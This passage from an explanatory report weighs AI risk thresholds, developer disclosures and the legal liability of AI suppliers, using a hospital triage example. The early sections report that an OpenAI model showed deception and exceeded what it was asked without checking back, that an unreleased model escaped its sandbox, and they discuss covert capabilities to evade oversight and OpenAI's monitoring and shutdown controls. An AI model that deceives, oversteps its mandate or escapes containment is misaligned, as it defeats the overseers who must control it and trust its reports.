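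The August report gives an example of the error that Ord and colleagues described. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's security findings, Anthropic found that one of its *classifiers*, the programs that detect dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The company then revised its view of the chemical and biological risk for that period. Its earlier estimate had depended on a safeguard that was not working as Anthropic believed.

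Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its conclusions in words, so readers could accept them and still disagree widely about the size of the risk. Its contents list describes severe misalignment of a pervasive and unknown kind as "very unlikely", and any catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of stopping the harm, which gives a risk of 2% (5% × 40%). Another might read them as 0.1% and 80%, which gives 0.02%, one-hundredth of the first estimate. Both estimates are upper bounds, since a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic.

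Much also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to get around oversight without detection. Anthropic has seen no serious sabotage, which is good evidence that there has been none if this claim is true. If the claim is false, that evidence is weak, and several of the other claims become weaker too.

Outside reviewers can check some of this. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI for dangerous abilities, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic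 had removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Five days later, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research, defined as AI that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. On 30 November, the company delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

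The blogger thezvi rightly notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic revealed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. If critics treat every such disclosure as proof of recklessness, other companies will have a reason to disclose less.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that in tests the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what people asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at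 working without human help.

The case shows that a company's own risk limit can stop the release of a valuable product. The reported reasons concern how the model behaved, whereas the published thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. OpenAI did not publish a limit for deception beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short of the company's standard or whether the company would hold back another that fell short by less. One cancelled release also does not show how many unsafe models a company has released.

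Shelving a model removes the risks that come with customer use, but the model can still pose a risk inside the company. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had then paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

On 18 November, OpenAI described its precautions for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research systems, the company can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Halting output would limit many accidents, but it would not recover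 model weights that had already been copied outside the company.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The delay was short in this case, since the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much safer the successor is, and "the bar" remains undefined.

### Numerical limits

Other dangerous industries do publish numbers, such as aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. The US nuclear regulator uses a limit of one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core, and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI companies set limits on risk too, but use them mainly to choose capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough for companies to base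 release decisions directly on them.

One method sets capability thresholds by working backwards from an accepted level of risk. If a company accepts a yearly probability of one in 10,000 that somebody uses its model in a mass-casualty attack, and expects 100 groups a year to try, each group's chance of success must be no more than one in a million. The company asks which model abilities would raise a group's chance above that, and makes those abilities the threshold. Most of these inputs are guesses, but critics can see and dispute them.

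A limit copied from another industry can allow far too much risk when applied to AI. A million copies of a model running around the clock would complete a billion hours of work in about six weeks, so a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow one every six weeks on average. An annual limit avoids this problem, but it still has to reflect the size of the harm, as Kalkar's rule on severity requires. If HSE's limit of one in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a billion deaths would be one in 100 billion a year, which is too low for any test to show that a model meets it.

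Critics object that any such number would be invented. Nuclear engineers can combine measured failure rates for pumps and valves, but nobody has such rates for the parts of a neural network. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accepts that arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are hard to construct for AI, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. A company could also adjust its guesses until they gave the answer it wanted.

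Even nuclear estimates have been too optimistic. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and at least five had melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, more than three times the US limit, although not all of those reactors were designed to meet it.

A company that releases a model accepts some probability of catastrophe, whether or not it states one. If it doesn't state a number, two directors may both approve a "low" annual risk without noticing that one means one in a thousand and the other one in a million, and the public won't notice either. For a catastrophe that kills a billion people, those probabilities amount to a million and a thousand expected deaths a year, respectively.

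The reply is right that choosing a limit is a value judgement and needs no data. Someone can decide that humanity should bear a risk of at most one in a million a year without knowing whether a given model meets that limit. But the objection is right about the estimate of a model's risk, so a company that publishes one should give a range, explain its reasons, and ask outsiders for their own figures. The company has shown that the risk is acceptable only if the whole range falls within the limit, a requirement that works roughly like a safety margin.

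### The case for stopping

Some people think that no company should be allowed to leave a risk of this kind in place. They argue, roughly, that the harm could be permanent and reach everyone, that nobody can show that its probability is small, and that no company or single government has the authority to accept such a risk for the whole world. Not building the systems would avoid the risk.

A strict demand for zero risk fails here, as elsewhere, because a world without more capable AI would still have pandemics and wars, some of which AI might prevent. But few supporters of the demand need it to be that strict. A public statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. The statement treats the present risk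 as unacceptable but does not require certainty before the prohibition is lifted.

Delaying more capable AI would also delay its benefits. If it would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a one-year pause would mean a million additional deaths. Judged only by expected deaths, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by more than one in a thousand. People who think the danger is around one in ten will find such a reduction easy to believe, provided that researchers use the year well, but people who think it is one in a million will not. This calculation also leaves out the later generations who would never exist if humanity died out, and including them strengthens the case for delay.

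The hardest practical objection is that a national ban may only move the work to other countries. Anthropic makes a similar argument about a single company stopping. The objection is a good reason to make a ban international and verify compliance, but a weaker reason to have no rule, because a few companies in a few countries currently do most of this work.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use, which is a serious problem if lawmakers meant to ban only future systems. Casar has since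 made a narrower ban on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

Pressure on the developers is also growing. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement against Anthropic's risk-taking with more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they still consider it imperative to build smarter AI. On the same day, Amodei urged the US government to arrange pauses in training. Unlike Anthropic's own six-week delay, a pause required by law would also bind its American competitors.

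## Liability for harm that happens despite compliance

A supplier can follow every rule that applies to it and still sell a triage system that leads to someone's death. Criminal courts decide whether anyone acted wrongly, civil courts decide whether anyone owes compensation, and regulators decide whether hospitals may keep using the system, so their conclusions can differ. Suppose one of the emergency department's five remaining deaths occurs after the AI ranks a woman's heart attack as indigestion and the nurse doesn't notice. The supplier may have committed no crime and still owe her family compensation, while the hospital rightly keeps the AI because ten more people a year would die without it.

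### Permitted risk in criminal law

Criminal negligence generally requires that a person could have foreseen and avoided the harm. Taken literally, this would make the triage supplier guilty every year, since it knows that about five patients will die at each hospital and could avoid causing those deaths by not selling its product. German criminal lawyers prevent that result with the doctrine of *permitted risk* (*erlaubtes Risiko*), under which harm from a socially accepted activity is not negligence if the people responsible took the required care.

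*Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) traces the idea of acceptable risk to industrialisation. A Munich court reportedly held in 1861 that running a railway was unlawful because it was dangerous, though Kızılırmak could not confirm the story. Ten years later, the jurist Carl Ludwig von Bar pointed out that some indispensable businesses are statistically certain to kill people over time. By 1919, Karl Binding had argued that nobody deserves blame for a risk that people can avoid only by giving up a useful activity.

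On Kızılırmak's account, the doctrine has roughly four conditions:

1. The activity benefits society enough to justify its dangers.
2. Nobody could obtain the benefit without some risk.
3. The defendant took precautions that brought the risk down to a level society tolerates.
4. Nothing in the particular situation called for more care than usual.

Permission to carry out an activity also covers the resulting harm. Otherwise a supplier could sell its product lawfully and then be convicted if the product caused a death.

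Scholars disagree about where the permitted-risk doctrine belongs in criminal law. Most think it limits the duty of care, so a careful supplier has not been negligent. Others consider it a justification, like self-defence. Critics object that people must tolerate a justified act, so a pedestrian would have no right to smash a delivery robot that was about to run her over. Either way, the supplier goes unpunished. Slovakia is one of the few countries whose criminal code contains a permitted-risk rule, which covers socially beneficial production and research.

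### Whether compliance settles the duty of care

Romano, in *Criminal Negligence and Acceptable Risk in the EU's AI Act*, describes permitted risk as a "margin of tolerance" within which operators who follow established precautions are not criminally liable for *generic negligence*. In Italian law, generic negligence is a lack of ordinary prudence, as opposed to breach of a specific written rule. Article 9 of the AI Act could be read as setting this margin, because it permits a system whose remaining risk is acceptable.

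Romano doesn't accept that compliance is a complete answer to a charge of negligence. Kızılırmak reports Romano's warning that risk management can create an illusion of acceptable risk when large companies reduce it to ticking boxes. Kızılırmak concludes that compliance is only an indicator of due care. A driver doing 80 km/h where the limit is 90 must still brake for a pedestrian who steps into the road. Similarly, a provider that could foresee harm from its system cannot rely on compliance with the AI Act alone.

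A provider can therefore be negligent about a danger it knew of, but what exactly it knew matters. The triage supplier knows that its system will miss about 2% of urgent cases, but not which ones. If it has taken every reasonable precaution, permitted risk covers any resulting deaths. Suppose three hospitals then report that the AI ranks patients who suddenly cannot speak as minor cases. The supplier records the reports in its risk management file, as the standard requires, and schedules a correction for the next update in six months. A patient with a stroke dies in the fifth month. The supplier may have followed its procedure perfectly, but it knew of a specific danger and could have warned every hospital the same day.

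There are good reasons not to let a standard decide the matter. Standards go out of date, and the companies that help write them have their own interests. The AI Act also lets the provider judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so if that judgement settled the criminal case, defendants would in effect acquit themselves. Permitted risk also depends on an activity's benefits, which Article 9 does not mention, so a risk file that meets the article may contain nothing about the first of the four conditions.

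Breaking a rule does not automatically prove negligence either. Kızılırmak treats the AI Act's duties on risk management, human oversight and instructions as possible sources of the duty of care, because they help prevent injuries. A missing log, by contrast, makes an accident harder to investigate, but it did not delay the woman's treatment.

The main objection is that engineers need to know beforehand what might send them to prison. If following the rules never guarantees protection, cautious companies may abandon useful products. Kızılırmak discusses two possible remedies: punishing only breaches of duties that legislation states explicitly, or punishing only breaches of "essential" duties. The first would excuse the supplier that failed to act on three reports of missed strokes, unless a statute set a deadline for warnings. The second is more attractive, but somebody still has to decide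 which duties are essential.

### Deaths for which nobody is guilty

Sometimes many people contribute to a death without any of them doing anything seriously wrong. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave six patients overdoses, and three of them died. Investigators found software errors, poor design and inadequate testing, but could not attribute the accidents to one person. With an AI system, the contributors can also include the people who chose its training data and those who supervise its use. Sachoulidou's *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* argues that the unpredictability of AI makes the problem worse, because the prosecution may be unable to link a particular person's mistake to the death.

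*Crimes without criminals* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2025) uses the term "hard AI crime" for harmful actions by an AI system that no human planned or could have foreseen. Where no causal link connects a person's conduct to the harm, Sachoulidou would accept a gap in criminal responsibility, because convicting the person most closely involved would violate the principle that punishment requires guilt. That seems right, since the woman's family has a claim to an explanation and perhaps to compensation, but neither requires a conviction.

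Legislatures can narrow the gap with *endangerment offences*, which punish people for creating a danger whether or not anybody is hurt. Italy's government approved one in August 2026. According to Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal*, it covers failure to adopt technical safety measures or adequate human oversight for high-risk AI, when this endangers life or public safety. It extends to gross negligence under certain conditions. Piva warned that the June draft put professional users and organisations at risk as well as developers. A hospital manager who dropped the nurse's check might therefore commit the offence before any patient died.

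Such an offence avoids the difficulty of proving what caused a particular death. It also gives companies a clearer rule than general negligence does, provided they can find out which measures the law requires. Industry observers quoted by Decode39 object that companies may face prosecution before the AI Act's technical standards are ready. The objection is serious while most of those standards are still drafts. Limiting the offence to gross negligence helps, since it would be hard to convict a company that made a reasonable guess about an unfinished standard.

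### The new Product Liability Directive

Civil law can hold a supplier liable without proof that it did anything wrong. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) imposes this liability for defective products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new directive treats software as a product, even when a hospital uses it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

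The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the preamble to the European Union's directive, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

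The directive does only a limited amount for victims of residual risk because it requires a defect. The woman's family must show that the AI was defective, not just that it made a mistake. They could argue that a triage system exists to prevent harm, because courts must take into account the failure of any product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". The supplier could answer that no way of sorting patients catches every emergency, and that under the directive, the existence of a better product does not by itself make this one defective. If a court agrees that the public cannot expect the system to miss fewer than 2% of urgent cases, the family receives nothing, even though the liability is nominally without fault.

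Several presumptions make the family's case easier. A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence after the family has made a plausible claim.
- The family shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The family shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

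The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the family shows that they are likely but would face excessive difficulty in proving them, for example because the technology is complex. The supplier may rebut any of these presumptions.

In the earlier example, the AI causes only five of the fifteen deaths among missed patients, and every family loses because none can prove the cause. A further presumption in the directive could reverse that result. Once a product is found defective, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of the defect. Death is typical of a missed heart attack, so the supplier might have to pay all fifteen families unless it can show which patients would have died anyway. At €2 million each, it would pay €30 million instead of nothing, although the AI did €10 million of harm. Awards in proportion to the probability of causation would be more accurate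 than either outcome.

### Compliance and undiscoverable defects

Under the directive, a product that breaches a relevant safety rule is presumed to be defective. The court takes the safety requirements into account, but it does not presume that a compliant product is safe. Following a harmonised standard gives a supplier a presumption of conformity, which can help it refute the charge that it broke the law, but the family may still prove a defect in another way.

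A supplier is not liable if the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements", meaning that the law made the defect unavoidable. For example, a statute might forbid triage systems from using a patient's age, which might cause them to miss heart attacks. Few AI suppliers will qualify for this exemption, because Article 9 and its standards leave nearly all such design choices to the provider.

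The directive also applies a year before the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses. So until December 2027, a family cannot establish the presumption of a defect by showing a breach of Article 9, though showing a breach of medical device law may have the same effect.

Another exemption covers defects that nobody could have discovered. The supplier must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to find the defect, so showing that it did not know about the defect itself is not enough. If a medical journal had described the uncommon stroke that no test patient had, the exemption would probably fail even if none of the supplier's competitors tested for it. This requirement is close to the strictest of the three yardsticks in the Kalkar case.

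For software, the exemption can also expire. The relevant period includes all the time the manufacturer controls the product, and a supplier that can still send updates has kept control. If researchers first describe the stroke in 2028, the supplier may be exempt for a death in 2027 but liable for one in 2029 if it could have updated the system and did not. Countries may remove the exemption for particular product categories when the public interest justifies it, and they may keep existing laws that do so.

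Victims of residual risk can therefore lose a claim either because the system was not defective or because nobody could have discovered the defect. The supplier measured the ordinary 2% of missed cases, so it cannot call them undiscoverable, but they may not amount to a defect. An AI that misses every case of an unknown kind of stroke is more plausibly defective, but nobody could have discovered the defect. The directive shifts the cost of some residual harm from patients to suppliers, but patients still bear much of it.

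Under the directive, a supplier cannot reduce its liability to a family by blaming the nurse who overlooked the AI's mistake, or limit it through a contract with the hospital. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, so a woman whom a hiring system rejects because of her sex must rely on equality law.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, such as those against the hospital. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims against hospitals and other deployers therefore still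 depend on national law, which varies between countries.

### Industry custom and safe harbours in the United States

American courts have long refused to let an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway because radios were cheap and useful, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them. The same reasoning would apply to triage suppliers if none of them tested for a well-documented kind of stroke.

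Some states have since moved the other way and created *safe harbours*, which protect companies that follow a recognised framework. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business sued by customers over a data breach a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a framework such as NIST's. Texas applied the idea to AI in a law that took effect in January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence against the state's attorney general if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's legislature included a similar defence in its 2024 AI Act, but postponed the law before it took effect.

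The Texas and Colorado defences apply only to enforcement by the state, so they would not stop the woman's family from suing over her death. Ohio's defence applies to private lawsuits, but only over data breaches. NIST's framework sets no tolerance for risk, so if a legislature extended Ohio's approach to injuries from AI, it would protect companies for following a process even if the level of risk they chose was too high.

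Medical device law has a better model. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a device that passed the FDA's full review of safety and effectiveness. The Court had allowed such claims in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where the FDA had cleared the device because it resembled an existing one. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through that easier route. Whatever one thinks of the immunity in *Riegel*, it makes sense to give more protection to a product that an independent authority has examined thoroughly than to one that only its maker has examined.

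### Who pays for one of the five deaths

Suppose the family can prove that the delay killed the woman, and a court would value the loss at €2 million. Both the supplier and the hospital followed the applicable rules.

| Rule | What the family must show | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | That the supplier or hospital took too little care | The family, if both were careful |
| Product Liability Directive | That the AI was defective | The supplier if it was, otherwise the family |
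| Strict liability for every death the AI causes | Only that the AI caused the death | The supplier |
| Compensation fund | That the AI missed her and she died | Whoever finances the fund |

One argument for strict liability is fairness. The supplier profits from all 100,000 patients, but under negligence the families of the five who die bear the loss from a system that made everyone else safer. If the supplier has to compensate them, it can raise its price and so spread the loss over everyone who benefits. Compensation of €2 million for each of the five deaths comes to €100 per patient.

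However, strict liability for AI alone could make patients less safe. Under negligence law, a hospital that doesn't use the AI pays nothing for the fifteen avoidable patient deaths a year if its staff take ordinary care. With the AI, it would pay an extra €10 million a year for compensation included in the supplier's price, plus €4 million for the nurse's check. A hospital that looked only at its accounts would reject the AI, and ten more patients would die each year. Applying strict liability to human mistakes as well would remove this incentive, because compensation would be €30 million a year without the AI and €10 million with it. New Zealand comes close to this with a public scheme that compensates patients for treatment injuries regardless of fault.

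A compensation fund can also deal with uncertain causes. It could pay each of the fifteen families €667,000, a third of the full amount, so that the total matched the €10 million of harm the AI caused. No family would need to prove that its relative was one of the five who died because of the AI, but the families of those five would receive only a third of their loss.

The way the fund raises money determines whether it improves safety. If every supplier pays the same levy, none of them saves anything by missing fewer urgent cases. A levy on each miss would work better. One miss in twenty leads to an avoidable death, so the expected harm from a miss is €100,000, and a levy of that amount would give suppliers the right incentive. They would also have a reason to hide misses, so somebody else would have to count them.

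The European Union's directive lets countries use compensation schemes for victims who cannot obtain compensation because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. It recommends funding the schemes from sources other than public revenue. It does not oblige any country to set one up, so a victim who fails to prove a defect may still receive no compensation.

### Insurance and financial guarantees

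Insurance doesn't lower the cost of compensating for ordinary residual harm. Paying the families of all the patients who die avoidably at 200 hospitals would cost about €2 billion a year. If the deaths are independent, the yearly total will rarely vary by more than about 6%, so an insurer would charge roughly €2 billion plus its own costs, and the supplier might as well pay the families directly.

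Insurance is more useful against a shared fault, but this is also the risk insurers least like to cover. If a faulty update doubled the number of missed cases at all 200 hospitals for a month, about 83 more patients would die, at a cost of about €167 million. An insurer that covered many products built on the same AI model could receive thousands of claims at once.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary policies. By November 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Specialist insurers sell separate cover for AI, but a hospital may wrongly assume that its old liability policy covers the triage system. If an excluded claim is larger than the liable company's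 assets, the victim bears the rest of the loss.

Voeneky and Schmidt (2022), in *Fostering the Common Good*, propose that companies pay a financial guarantee into a fund before selling a high-risk AI product, with the amount proportionate to the product's risk. Independent experts would assess that risk and collect data on how the product performed in use. The proposal resembles rules that require banks to hold capital against losses. Voeneky and Schmidt argue that neither permits nor lawsuits are enough, because companies can circumvent permit procedures and may prefer large profits now to a small and uncertain chance of paying damages later. Some also avoid full payment through settlements or bankruptcy.

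A financial guarantee would help most with a start-up that has €50 million in assets but could cause €500 million of damage. The start-up could not deposit the full amount, so a strict requirement would keep it off the market and favour large competitors. Companies could pool their deposits, since they are unlikely to all have their worst accident in the same year, but pooling works less well if they all build on the same model. Experts would also have to estimate the risk with little information, because the product would not yet have a record.

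### Whether a compliance defence makes companies safer

Weil's objection to regulation, that a company has little reason to do more than the rules require, is even stronger if compliance also protects the company from lawsuits. The earlier example in which only one bereaved family in five sues and wins shows both sides of the argument. Under strict liability, the nurse's check would change the hospital's expected damages as follows:

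| | Expected damages without the check | Expected damages with the check | Saving from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compliance defence | €4 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| Complete defence for hospitals with the check | €4 million | €0 | €4 million |

The check costs €4 million a year, so the hospital breaks even on it with the defence and loses money without it. Supporters of safe harbours are therefore right that a defence can make companies more willing to comply when victims rarely sue.

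Suppose the hospital could then buy an improvement that costs €300,000 a year and prevents one more death. Without a compliance defence, the improvement would save the hospital €400,000 in expected damages, so the hospital should buy it. With the defence, the hospital already pays no damages, so the improvement saves it nothing. The defence therefore gives the hospital more reason to take the required precaution but less reason to take any further ones.

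Fines can solve the first problem without creating the second. If inspectors had a one-in-seven chance of detecting the missing check, and the fine was €15 million, dropping the check would mean an expected penalty of slightly more than €2 million. Avoiding that penalty, together with the saving in damages, would cover the cost of the check, and the hospital would still have a reason to prevent the remaining deaths. This is essentially Shavell's case for combining regulation with liability. It depends on inspectors carrying out inspections, and New York City's experience with hiring software shows that they may not.

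Where enforcement is weak, a partial defence may be a reasonable second choice. A court could presume that a compliant company took due care but let the claimant prove otherwise, for example by showing that the company ignored reports of a specific fault. That would reward compliance without protecting a company that waited six months to correct a known danger.

### Whether the system may stay in use

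A court can award the family €2 million without ordering the hospital to switch off the AI. The regulator has to ask whether the death changes the estimate of the risk, and often it does not. If a hospital expects five avoidable deaths a year, the fifth is sad but expected. Ten or more would happen by chance in only about 3% of years, so a hospital that recorded ten should find out why. A single death can also justify reopening the decision to allow the AI if it reveals a hazard that nobody had identified, such as a type of stroke that the AI was not known to miss.

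The supplier may have a financial reason to delay its response to a fault. Under the European Union's directive, courts consider a recall or similar safety measure when they decide whether a product was defective, so a supplier that withdraws its system gives earlier victims evidence against it. But the supplier is also liable if it fails to provide an update needed to keep the system safe. If a fault is still injuring people at 200 hospitals, future claims will usually cost the supplier more than a recall would add to the cost of past ones. If the fault is rare and few victims would ever trace it to the AI, the supplier has less financial reason to act, and the regulator cannot rely on its self-interest.
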